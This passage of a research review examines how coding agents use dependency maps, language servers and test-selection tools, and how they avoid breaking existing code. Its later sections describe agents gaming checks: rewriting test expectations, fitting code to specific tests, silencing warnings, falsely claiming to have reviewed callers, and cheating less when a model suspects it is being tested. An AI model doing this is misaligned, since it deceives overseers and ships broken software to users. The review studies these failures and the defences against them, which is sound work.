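For every model except Kimi K2.5, these savings are larger than CodeGraph's best result, which was a drop of about 3% that could be chance. The diagram contains names and arrows but no source code, which may be why it added less to the conversation than CodeGraph's long answers. With GPT-5-mini, a picture cut input tokens by 25%, while a text version of the same links cut them by 17%. All four models are weaker than the best current ones, which would probably find the code without a diagram.

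Ma and colleagues also varied when GPT-5-mini could see the picture. Seeing it during the search for the faulty code helped slightly, as the table shows. When the agent had to inspect a function's dependents just before editing it, the share of tasks solved fell from 55.0% to 50.0%. When it looked at them after writing the fix, the share was 51.6%. They suggest that the extra code distracted the agent or led it to make unnecessary changes.

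This is discouraging, because a list of callers should do most to prevent damage just before an edit. But the result comes from one small model and one format. The pass rate also combines failed fixes with broken behaviour, and the researchers didn't report the two separately, so the agent may have broken less old code and still solved fewer tasks.

### What current products offer

Several widely used agents can now query language servers, but most leave the setup to the user. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, a language server can automatically report type errors and warnings after every edit. The agent can also use it to find all references to a function or trace the chain of calls. The feature stays off until the user installs both a plugin for the programming language and the server program, and it is not available in cloud sessions. Anthropic's plugin catalogue shows about 110,000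 installations for the Python server.

Claude Code reports errors automatically but lists callers only on request. Anthropic warns that a badly configured language server may falsely report missing imports in a repository with many packages, and that some servers need a lot of memory on large projects.

The command-line version of GitHub Copilot offers similar queries, including a function's incoming and outgoing calls. GitHub says Copilot uses a language server instead of text search whenever one is available, whereas Xu's experiment let the agents choose. GitHub also says the servers' compact answers save tokens, but it gives no figures, and Xu measured higher token use for the two stronger models. Copilot can also have the server rename a symbol and update every reference in one step. Xu didn't test this, but it would avoid most of the missed call sites.

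Microsoft's Visual Studio editor also gives Copilot such tools. GitHub (2025) announced an opt-in preview for C++ that finds references, shows class hierarchies and follows call chains. Microsoft's *Unlock language-specific rich symbol context using new find_symbol tool* (2026) describes how agent mode gained the editor's own functions for finding references and definitions. Docker's *LSP Tool* describes a comparable set of tools for Docker's agent.

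Adoption has been uneven, though. OpenCode's *LSP Servers* describes built-in servers for many languages that report errors to the agent, but OpenCode's rewritten second version has none yet. That version accepts the old setting but does not start a server, according to OpenCode's *LSP*.

Xu argues that models should learn during training when to consult a language server, because offering them the tool changes their behavior so little. *SWE-Master* (2026) moves in that direction by giving language-server tools to an agent whose model was further trained on software tasks.

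## Do agents that are told which tests are at risk break less?

Most experiments with dependency tools count the files an agent finds, the tasks it solves or the tokens it uses, but the main result for TDAD, a test-mapping tool built by Alonso and colleagues, is a count of broken tests. A small model broke 155 previously passing tests with TDAD and 562 without it, which they report as a 70% reduction in regressions. But nearly all of the reduction came from two tasks, and the number of patches that broke something hardly changed.

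### How TDAD matches tests to code

TDAD parses a Python repository into a graph of files, functions, classes and tests. Besides the usual edges for calls, imports and inheritance, it adds edges from each test to the code the test is supposed to exercise. It infers these largely from file names, matching `test_money.py` with `money.py`, for example. If no source file matches, TDAD shortens the test file's name until one does, and if several match, it prefers the one in the nearest folder. Django names many of its test files `tests.py`, and TDAD links those to source files in the nearest enclosing folder that does not hold tests.

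For a changed file, TDAD looks for affected tests by four routes and scores each test it finds:

score = 0.7 × (weight of the route) + 0.3 × (confidence in the link)

| Route from the changed code to the test | Weight | Confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct link | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.965 |
| File-level dependency | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.710 |
| Chain of one to three calls | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.658 |
| Import of the changed file | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.485 |

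A test found by several routes keeps its highest score, and TDAD lists at most 50 tests by default. With these values, the formula always ranks the four routes in the same order. A match between file names is a guess, but it ranks above a chain of calls that TDAD has read from the code.

If each of the shop's tests had its own file and the agent edited `money.py`, `test_money` would score 0.965, and `test_cart` and `test_invoice` would score at least 0.658 through their chains of calls. Like other methods that rely on the call graph, TDAD could miss `test_export` and `test_report`, so its list is not a safe selection.

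The agent receives the result as a text file, `test_map.txt`. A 20-line instruction tells it to search the file once it has fixed the bug, run the related tests and repair any failures before it submits.

### A 70% reduction from two tasks

In the first phase, Alonso and colleagues ran Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open model, on the first 100 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They compressed the model to run on consumer hardware and gave it a context window of 32,000 tokens and 15 minutes per task. One arm used the default prompt. A second added instructions for test-driven development, in which a programmer writes a failing test before the code that makes it pass. The third combined test-driven development with the map.

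| | Default prompt | Test-first instructions | Test map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 31 | 31 | 29 |
| Tasks with a patch | 86 | 75 | 74 |
| Previously passing tests run | 9,245 | 8,040 | 8,536 |
| Tests broken | 562 (6.08%) | 799 (9.94%) | 155 (1.82%) |
| Patches that broke at least one test | 26 (30.2%) | 25 (33.3%) | 25 (33.8%) |
| Patches that broke every such test | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The map arm broke 407 fewer tests than the default arm. In one task from Astropy, an astronomy library, the default agent's patch broke all 322 tests and the patch made with the map broke 12. In another Astropy task, the default agent's patch broke all 80 tests, while the agent with the map submitted no patch and so broke none. These two tasks account for 390 of the 407. On the other 98 tasks, the default arm broke 160 tests (1.81% of those run) and the map arm broke 143 (1.74%).

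Alonso and colleagues reasonably prefer to count tests, because a patch that breaks 322 of them does more harm than a patch that breaks one. But tests within a task don't fail independently. One faulty line can stop a file from loading, and then every test that needs the file fails. Something like this probably happened in the tasks where every test failed, and the difference between three such patches and one could easily be chance. This kind of damage is also the easiest to notice. An agent doesn't need a map to avoid it, because running any one of the tests before submitting would reveal it.

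The data are compatible with anything from an 11-point fall to an 18-point rise in the share of patches that broke something. In their survey *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) also conclude that the result is evidence that a smaller share of tests broke, but not that a smaller share of patches were harmful.

The agent left 26 patches empty with the map, up from 14 with the default prompt. The map is unlikely to be the cause, because the agent left 25 empty with test-first instructions and no map. Alonso and colleagues suggest instead that the agent held back when the map showed a high risk. The extra instructions in both arms may have used up time or context. An agent that submits fewer patches has fewer chances to break anything, so a count of broken tests favours the map arm over the default prompt.

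Phase one also says little about the damage that a dependency map is meant to prevent. Alonso and colleagues report that no patch in any arm both fixed its issue and broke an existing test. If so, every broken test came from a patch that had failed anyway, and the experiment contains no case of a correct edit that harmed distant code. (The count would be zero by definition if they used the benchmark's standard label, which requires all the existing tests to pass as well.)

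### Do test-first instructions make things worse?

The agent with test-first instructions broke 799 tests, the most of any arm. Alonso and colleagues call this the "TDD Prompting Paradox". They suggest that the long instructions may have pushed useful code out of a small context window, and that the agent may have attempted more ambitious fixes that touched more files.

This result also depends on a few tasks. In three Django tasks, the patches broke all 352, 148 and 103 tests. The default agent broke four tests in the first of these and submitted no patch in the other two. Without the five tasks that the paper singles out for severe damage, the arm with test-first instructions has the lowest share of broken tests, at 1.59%, compared with 1.74% with the map and 1.84% with the default prompt. Excluding the worst cases is a poor way to measure harm, but it shows that a few tasks can change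 the ranking of the three arms.

Many developers recommend the practice. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about coding agents, calls "Use red/green TDD" a succinct way to get better results. Experiments that measure tasks solved, without a separate count of regressions, give mixed answers:

- *SWE-Skills-Bench* (2026) tested 98 public skills, which are instruction files that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. For 92 of them, it found no statistically significant effect. According to Liang and colleagues, one test-first skill solved one more task out of 14 with Claude Haiku 4.5, and another solved one fewer out of ten.
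- *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) had agents build 20 web applications. A test-driven workflow raised accuracy by 23.7 points with Claude Sonnet but did not consistently help Qwen3.5, which had trouble when it had to write the code and interpret the test failures itself.
- *TDFlow* reached 94.3% on SWE-bench Verified when it received tests written by people. Its developers conclude that writing good tests is now the main obstacle.

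These results fit the idea that a test-first procedure helps when the tests are good and the model can interpret their failures. Phase one used a weak model that had to write its own tests, so its result may not apply to current agents.

### A second model, and a tool that improved itself

Between the two phases, Alonso and colleagues let Claude Code improve TDAD automatically. In each of 15 rounds, Claude Code read the history of attempts and made one change to the tool. If the tool's own unit tests failed, the system undid the change. Otherwise it ran the new version on ten SWE-bench tasks. If the resolve rate was higher, the system saved that version as the new best. If it was lower, the system restored the previous best, and if it was tied, the system left the change in place.

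To prevent Claude Code from altering its own grading, the researchers made the evaluation script read-only and checked its fingerprint. They also required a return to the best version after five rejected rounds in a row.

The loop kept four changes. The most useful came in the first round and cut the instruction from 107 lines to 20. The text map was added in the fifth. Alonso and colleagues report that the resolve rate rose from 12% to 60% over the whole loop, with no regressions. The two figures probably come from different sets of tasks, because 12% is impossible on ten tasks but fits three out of 25. The safeguards protected the grading script but could not stop the loop from favouring changes that happened to suit its ten tasks. The loop also selected changes by tasks solved, and no regressions occurred in any round, so it provided no evidence about which changes prevent regressions.

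The loop also makes it unclear which version of TDAD produced the count of 155 broken tests in phase one. The paper credits the 20-line instruction and the text map with the phase-one result, but it describes both as products of the loop, which it places after phase one.

Phase two tested the improved tool on 25 other tasks, with the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in OpenCode.

| | Without TDAD | With TDAD |
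|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 6 | 8 |
| Tasks with a patch | 10 | 17 |
| Patches that broke a test | 0 | 0 |

Since neither arm broke anything, phase two cannot show that TDAD prevents regressions. The gain in tasks solved is also small. The agent solved four tasks with TDAD that it had failed without it, and failed two that it had solved without it. Chance would split six tasks at least that unevenly about two times in three. The paper reports that TDAD raised the share of patches that solved their task from 60% to 62%, but the 62% counts only 13 of the 17 patches. With all 17, the share is 47%.

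The larger number of patches may have little to do with the map. *Self-Harness* (2026) raised the same model's pass rate on SWE-bench Verified from 19.5% to 41.5% by adding a second agent to verify the patch and an instruction to inspect the changes and run targeted tests. It doesn't mention a dependency map. In one Django task, the agent submitted its patch without successfully running the relevant tests under the original harness. Under the new one, it ran 49 tests before submitting and solved the task.

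### Later experiments on stronger models

As of early December 2026, TDAD appears to have no published replication. No published experiment appears to count the tests a stronger model breaks with and without an impact-analysis or test-selection tool. Several experiments come close, but each leaves out part of the comparison.

Chen, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?*, gave agents a tool called TestPrune that runs a small set of existing tests. A language model reads the issue and identifies the functions most likely to be at fault, then picks ten test files. TestPrune runs the tests in those files, records which lines of the suspected functions each test covers, and repeatedly chooses the test that covers the most lines not yet covered. On average it keeps nine tests, which take 52 seconds to run, compared with almost 24 minutes for the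 full suite. The prompt tells the agent to run them at the start and again after writing a patch.

| Agent and model | Tasks | Solved without TestPrune | Solved with TestPrune | Newly solved | Newly failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 300 (Lite) | 170 | 186 | 24 | 8 |
| Trae Agent, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 500 (Verified) | 325 | 351 | 43 | 17 |

Both gains are unlikely to be chance (p = 0.008 and p = 0.001), and the average cost per task fell by 23% and 8%. In one Django task, the agent's first patch fixed the reported case but broke simpler ones. The selected tests revealed this immediately, and the agent repaired it six steps later. Without those tests, the agent found the problem later and never reached a correct fix. In many of the newly failed tasks, the selected tests passed without covering the specific bug, and the agent took this as proof that its work was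 finished.

These results are the best evidence that running selected tests helps an agent, but Chen and colleagues report only tasks solved, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from preventing regressions. TestPrune also chooses tests from the issue, before any edit exists. In the shop, five tests run the single line of `parse_amount`, and any one of them covers it. TestPrune would ask a model to choose among them, and the model could easily keep `test_money` and `test_cart` but drop `test_export`. TestPrune aims to cover each line with few tests, which conflicts with checking every caller.

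In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the same Qwen3-Coder 30B used in phase one on all 500 Verified tasks. Their system makes several attempts at a fix and runs the agent's own test for the bug on the code with and without each patch. It solved 264 tasks, and still solved 261 without the checks on existing tests and on whether the agent's test reached the changed lines. This small drop is weak evidence against regression checks because they had almost no influence in this system. A patch that passed the agent's own test scored 1.2 if it also passed the other checks and 1.0 if it didn't, and a score of 1.0 was enough to end the search.

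*GhostAPI-V* (2026) does count regressions, but in a narrower setting, where agents move code from one internal programming interface to another. The agents had to revise 72 patches that were already correct. They broke seven when they simply tried again, four when they received test results, and none when they received the study's full diagnostics. Breaking none of the 72 is still compatible with a true rate of about 4%, but the pattern suggests that specific feedback makes agents less likely to break correct patches.

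The CodeGraph experiments in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* included a command that lists the test files covering a given source file, similar to TDAD's map. The experiments measured costs and pass rates, not regressions.

Developers can also use a hook, a command that the harness runs automatically at a fixed point, so that testing does not depend on the agent's initiative. CircleCI (2026), which sells a continuous integration service, recommends running the affected tests when the agent commits a change and saving the full suite for the end of the session. It also recommends limiting retries so that the agent does not work on the same failing test forever. This is sensible advice, but no published trial appears to have measured how many regressions such a hook prevents.

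### What a convincing trial would need

The number of tasks needed depends mainly on how often the agent breaks something without help. The table shows how many tasks each arm needs for an 80% chance of detecting a tool that halves that rate, at the usual 5% significance threshold.

| Share of tasks with a regression, without the tool | Where that rate occurred | Tasks needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
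| 30% | Patches in TDAD's phase one | about 120 |
| 16% | Claude Opus 4.7 on TensorBench | about 255 |
| 10% | (for comparison) | about 430 |
| 2.5% | Single requests in BOBA-Bench | about 1,840 |

Giving every arm the same tasks would lower these numbers somewhat. Drawing many tasks from the same project would raise them, because the results would be less independent.

Choosing tasks in which agents often break existing tests can keep the trial affordable. In *WideSWE* (2026), which tests changes across several repositories, six of seven combinations of model and harness kept at least 98.5% of existing tests passing when they fixed bugs. When they added features, the range was 87.4% to 98.0%. Bug fixes therefore leave few broken tests for a tool to prevent, so a trial should favour new features and changes to shared code.

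The projects should also have slow test suites, because a map of tests adds little when an agent can run the whole suite. In an example from *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (2026), Codex found the affected tests in jsoup, a Java library for web pages, by running all of them.

An experiment would need at least four arms to find out what causes any improvement. One agent would work without help, and another would only be told to run relevant tests before submitting. A third would receive the same instruction and a real map of the tests at risk. The fourth would receive a map that looks the same but lists random tests, like Bellam's placebo tools. If the third arm did no better than the second, any benefit would come from running tests, not from knowing which ones to run. A fifth arm, in which the harness runs the affected tests itself, would show how much it matters that agents forget to run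 them.

The main outcome should be the share of *all* tasks in which the agent breaks at least one previously passing test. Researchers should report empty patches separately, since an agent could otherwise appear safer by doing less. They should choose this measure before the experiment, run each condition several times, and rerun each broken test on the old code to rule out random failures. They should also record whether the agent consulted the dependency map.

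BOBA-Bench has 5,600 requests, more than enough even for the lowest rate in the table. Since a map cannot list hidden tests, a trial would have to use the variant in which Cuadron and Gupta left the tests from earlier requests in the repository. Agents would break less in that variant, so the trial would need more requests. A tool that failed on such small projects might still help in a larger codebase.

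## Can an agent satisfy the checks without preserving behaviour?

An agent gains nothing by distorting a list of callers or tests that it reads only for its own use. It can gain something when a tool's result determines whether its work is accepted, for instance when a harness accepts a change only if every listed test passes. The agent can then finish either by keeping the software working or by getting a passing result some other way. The latter is called gaming the check, or reward hacking.

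Training can make this worse. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the score is based on passing tests and keeping the impact set small, a careful repair and a successful shortcut get the same score. *Truthgate* (2026), which checks coding agents against a record they cannot edit, cites research in which reward hacks learned in real coding environments led to broader misbehaviour.

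### How a wrong invoice can pass every test

Suppose the shop's agent makes the one-line edit to `parse_amount`, and a dependency tool correctly lists the five tests at risk. The agent runs them and all five fail. It correctly changes the expected value in `test_money` from 12.5 to 1250, but it also changes `test_cart` from 20.0 to 2000 and updates the other three tests in the same way. All 20 tests now pass, but a customer with a $20 order still receives an invoice for $2000.

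The tool did its job here, but the correct change to `test_money` and the wrong change to `test_cart` look alike. Other superficial responses also resemble honest work:

| Response | Superficial version in the shop | Honest version |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a test | `test_cart` now expects 2000 | `test_money` now expects 1250 |
| Fitting code to the listed tests | `cart_total` returns dollars only for the two prices in `test_cart` | `cart_total` returns dollars for every cart |
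| Silencing a warning | A comment makes the type checker skip a faulty line | A comment marks a warning that a programmer has checked and found to be false |
| Copying a function | A new `parse_cents` that nothing calls leaves the impact set empty | The team adds `parse_cents` and moves the callers to it one by one |
| Reporting a check as done | "I reviewed all callers", when the agent opened none | The agent opened them |

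Researchers have observed agents changing tests, fitting code to them and falsely reporting on their work. Agents might also silence warnings or copy functions to satisfy a dependency tool, but this is conjecture. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have examined agents gaming dependency or static-analysis tools.

The closest study is *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), where "dependency" means outside software that a project needs. Agents setting up projects sometimes made up replacements for missing dependencies. Telling them not to made this less common but did not stop it, and some agents broke rules they had just quoted. The samples were small.

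### An audit of ordinary work

Agents in TensorBench could game the score because they wrote the tests for their own new features. Yan and Kjolstad had two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, review the code changes and new tests from all 1,393 runs. The models looked for weakened or deleted existing tests, new tests that pass whatever the code does, new tests that never use the requested function, and patches with no real code. They also judged whether each run as a whole showed a pattern of gaming.

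| Model | Runs with a verdict (of 199) | Pattern of gaming | Existing test weakened | Added test that cannot fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 199 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 199 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 138 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 196 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 188 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 112 | 5.4% | 1.8% | 17.9% |
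| Qwen3-Coder | 141 | 17.0% | 1.4% | 25.5% |

Agents rarely weakened existing tests the way the shop's agent weakened `test_cart`. It happened in about eight of the 1,173 runs with a verdict. Tests that cannot fail were much more common among the two weakest agents, and they make those agents' pass rates look better than their work. Poor programmers also write such tests, so they don't prove that an agent was gaming the checks.

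The audit probably understates how often agents change tests in ordinary use. The task descriptions told the agents not to run the test suite, so many never saw a failing test they might have changed. Claude Opus 4.7 ran tests in only 33 of its 129 successful runs.

The verdicts are also uncertain. The two judges agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For five of the agents, a run got a verdict only if both judges agreed, which left 220 runs without one. Neither judge assessed runs by its own model, so the verdicts for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each come from a single judge.

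### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

A passing test normally doesn't show whether the agent solved the task or found a shortcut. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this ambiguity by making honest success impossible. It takes 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 short programming problems from LiveCodeBench, and uses a model to alter the tests so that they contradict the task description. In the "one-off" version, one test expects a wrong value, as if `test_cart` expected 21.0 for the $20 cart. In the "conflicting" version, the tests contradict each other, as if `test_cart` expected both 20.0 and 21.0.

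Agents had instructions not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong, so any agent that passed had broken its instructions. GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Claude Opus 4.1 passed about half of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks.

On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mostly by editing the tests. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including code that recognised the test and code that redefined when two values count as equal. A harness that only forbids test edits would therefore stop much of the cheating by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, but less of it by GPT-5 and o3.

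The wording of the instructions strongly affected how often models cheated on the short problems. When told to implement the function, pass all tests and leave the tests alone, GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of the conflicting problems. With the strictest wording, which told them to stop if a test was flawed, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66% to 54%. If a harness gives an agent a list of tests at risk and tells it to make them pass, this can encourage cheating when one of the tests is out of date. It would be safer to ask the agent to report any listed test that contradicts the task.

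The rates are less exact than they look. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reused the SWE-bench tasks and had to drop 54 of 348 one-off and 66 of 348 conflicting tasks because the altered test files were broken. The rates also describe an unusual situation in which the agent has no honest way to pass, so they don't show how often agents cheat when they could pass honestly.

Later benchmarks come closer to normal work. *SpecBench* (2026) has 30 tasks, ranging from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. Agents can see tests that check each feature separately, while hidden tests combine the same features. Every leading agent got nearly perfect scores on the visible tests but lower scores on the hidden ones, and the gap was larger for smaller models. A dependency map poses a similar risk if it lists a function's direct tests but omits a test that combines the function with other code.

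*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants shortcuts in 89 command-line tasks, such as a hidden copy of the solution, and records whether the agent opens them. Every recorded case is real, but the benchmark cannot detect other shortcuts, so its rates are minimums.

Counting every test edit as cheating can instead flag legitimate work. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts every change to the test code as hacking, including in some runs where the agent's answer was correct. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists a Django task under test tampering because the agent added a separate test file after acknowledging an instruction not to modify tests. That broke a rule, but the agent may have just been checking its fix. In the shop example, such a count would treat the correct change to `test_money` as cheating.

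### What system cards say about newer models

Newer models cheat less on impossible tasks, according to their developers. *Reward Hacking* summarises Anthropic's system card (a report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, which gives a cheating rate of 37.5% on impossible coding problems, or 20.0% when the model is told not to hack. The rates for the older Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. Anthropic found no clear case in which Mythos Preview took deceptive actions unrelated to its task.

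A lower rate is less reassuring if the model behaves better because it suspects a test. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, reports that in 43% of automated audit transcripts the model internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) puts the figure at 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. The card gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour, cheema argues, so readers cannot adjust the other results for it.

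One small experiment on the closely related Claude Fable 5.2 suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task with a planted shortcut and added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With that line, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%. The previous version's rate fell only from 57% to 53%.

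Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across peralice's whole benchmark, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. In some of those runs, Fable said its solution used different numbers from the ones in its code. A harness that accepted an agent's claim to have checked every caller could be misled in the same way. These results come from a few days' work, and peralice calls them tentative.

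### Gaming, or just stopping too early?

A simpler explanation for most of the broken code in earlier sections is that the agent ran some tests, saw them pass and stopped. Cuadron and Gupta found this pattern in BOBA-Bench. On TensorBench, GPT-5.5 had 19 failed runs in which every test it had written passed but an older test broke. An agent trying to game the score would have had a reason to deal with the older test too, so in these runs GPT-5.5 seems not to have known that it had broken one.

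*SpecBench* treats the gap between visible and hidden test results as a measure of reward hacking, but this gap, too, could come from honest misunderstanding. An agent that misunderstands how two features interact would pass the tests of each feature alone and fail the tests that combine them. Lack of skill would explain the larger gaps of smaller models at least as well as reward hacking does.

The cheating in ImpossibleBench is harder to explain innocently, because the agents had clear instructions and broke them. But some of it depended on what the harness allowed. When Zhong and colleagues let agents end the task by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The OpenAI models apparently often cheated because the harness kept sending back failed tests and offered no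 accepted way to stop.

Intent can be unclear even in a single run. In one Django task, the description specified new option names in place of outdated ones, but the altered test passed only if the old name took precedence. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that passed the test and justified it as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

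The agent's intent makes no difference to the customer with the $2000 invoice, but it affects which remedy works. An agent that stops too early needs more information, such as a better list of tests at risk. An agent that games its checks can use that list to find out which tests it has to pass, so its work needs a check it cannot influence.

### What passing tests leaves unproved

Honest patches that pass all the tests can still be unacceptable. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, asked four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest to review 296 patches that five models wrote for SWE-bench Verified. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. METR's counts imply that 265 of the patches passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31, which failed, to check whether the tests reject good patches. They did so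 on only one of 27 issues.

After adjusting for how strict reviewers are, METR found that the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The maintainers approved only 68% of 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, so METR divided the models' merge rates by 0.68. On average, a model's adjusted merge rate was 24 percentage points below its adjusted score on the tests.

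The maintainers could reject a patch for failing to fix the issue, for breaking other code or for poor quality. Many rejections concerned style and project conventions, so the review does not show that half of the patches were broken. But some patches that passed the benchmark's tests broke other code that those tests did not check.

Several features of the review may have made the models look worse than they are. Each model had one attempt and, unlike a human contributor, could not respond to comments. The newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and OpenAI had stopped using SWE-bench Verified the month before METR published. But the maintainers ignored missing tests, which favoured the models.

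*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark based on this kind of judgement. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, had more than 20 maintainers write tasks for their own projects. They spent over 40 hours on each task and listed the faults that would stop them from merging a change. A solution with any of these faults scores zero. The others receive a weighted score that also covers readability, style and similar qualities.

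In one task, from a C++ project called jsonschema, the agent must send every warning through a new function, `LOG_WARNING`. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of long warnings and wrote the remaining lines directly to the error output. The output looks the same today, but if somebody later changes where `LOG_WARNING` writes, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another. No test of current behaviour would reveal this problem, just as nothing in the shop's functions shows that the exported file is in dollars.

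Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) uses larger changes and 43% more merge-blocking criteria. Some of these criteria test thoroughness, meaning whether the agent meets unwritten requirements that it could work out from the request and the code. For example, the request may describe a bug in one place when the same bug exists in parallel code. The shop's issue also has an unwritten requirement, that invoices stay in dollars.

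| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |

In November 2026, Anthropic reported 49.1% on version 2.0 for Claude Fable 5.2. This is an average score, not the share of changes that a maintainer would merge. It also combines broken behaviour with other faults, so it doesn't show how often agents damage distant code.

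### Tests that the agent cannot change

The simplest defence against rewritten tests is to restore the original test files before scoring, as the harness did in one ImpossibleBench experiment. This stopped agents from passing by editing tests, but not from writing code to fit particular tests. It helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, which relied on editing tests, and performance on the normal tasks stayed high. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, protects its hidden tests in a similar way, and Alonso and colleagues made TDAD's grading script read-only.

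Real projects cannot freeze their tests, because correct changes make some of them obsolete. If the shop's harness restored all 20 original tests, it would reject every correct solution, since `test_money` would still expect 12.5. A workable compromise is to let the agent propose changes to tests, run the old versions as well, and ask a person to approve each old test's failure. The owners would approve the new `test_money` and see at once that something was wrong with `test_cart`.

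Hiding the tests is a stronger measure. In ImpossibleBench, hiding them brought the cheating rate close to zero, but the agents also solved fewer of the normal tasks. The protection weakens if the harness reports results and lets the agent try again, because each report reveals something about the tests. Averaged over all the models, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the pass rate on normal SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%. Those agents could already see the tests, so the increase came more from repeated failure than from leaked information.

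A project could let the agent run a short list of selected tests while it works, then run the full original suite on a clean copy after it submits. The full run would catch code fitted to the selected tests only if other tests use different inputs. In the shop example, it would miss the version of `cart_total` that returns dollars only for the two prices in `test_cart`, because `test_invoice` uses the same cart. It is much harder to fit code to tests with random inputs, such as those in TensorBench.

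### Recomputing the impact set

A tool that computes the impact set from the function an agent says it will change can miss the effects of the agent's actual edits. Suppose the agent adds `parse_cents`, which nothing calls yet, and the tool correctly reports that the addition affects no existing code. The agent then changes `cart_total` to call the new function but doesn't convert the result back to dollars. The invoices are wrong again, but the reported impact set is still empty.

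To fix this, the tool should compare the submitted version with the starting version, treat every changed function as an edit, and search backwards from each one. It would then find that `cart_total` had changed and list `render_invoice`. It should search the old call graph as well as the new one, as CodePlan does, to catch callers whose arrows disappeared during the edit.

This should work in principle, but no published experiment appears to have tested it as a defence against gaming. A recomputed impact set also has all the gaps in its call graph, so it would still miss `run_export`. Nor can it show that copying a function was a bad idea. If both versions of the shop's parser remain in use, a programmer who later fixes a fault in one may forget the other, and no arrow in the call graph connects them. For these reasons, agents should not be rewarded for a small impact set, which is more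 useful as a list of code to check.

### Planting faults to test the tests

Mutation testing is one way to find tests that prove nothing because they cannot fail. A tool plants a small fault in the program, like those in Musco and colleagues' study, and runs the tests. If they all still pass, they do not check the code that contains the fault. For example, a version of `test_invoice_footer` that uses real prices but checks only the thank-you line would still pass with a fault planted in `cart_total`.

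In a related check, FrontierCode runs the agent's new tests on the original code, where they must fail, because a test that passes before the feature exists does not test the feature. This would catch many of the empty tests in TensorBench. Neither *Introducing FrontierCode* nor *FrontierCode 2.0* reports how many bad tests the check caught.

Both methods measure whether a test is sensitive to the code, but not whether it expects the right answer. The rewritten `test_cart`, which expects 2000, fails on the original code and passes on the new code, so it satisfies FrontierCode's check. It would also detect most faults planted in `cart_total`. The original `test_cart`, which expects 20.0, would fail FrontierCode's check because it passes on the original code, as any test of existing behaviour should. That check therefore suits tests for new features but not tests that protect existing ones.

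Each planted fault also requires another run of the tests, so ten faults would take nearly four hours with SymPy's 23-minute suite. Regression test selection can shorten this by running only the tests that reach each fault.

### Reviewers, human and otherwise

Someone has to decide whether a changed expectation is what the project wants. A second model could do some of this work, but the evidence is mixed. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, model reviewers caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short programming problems. On the SWE-bench tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and the stronger Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%. The reviewers missed some cheating that came with a plausible explanation, like the one about backward compatibility. Current models may be better reviewers, but the newer models tested in BOBA-Bench judged finished code barely better than chance.

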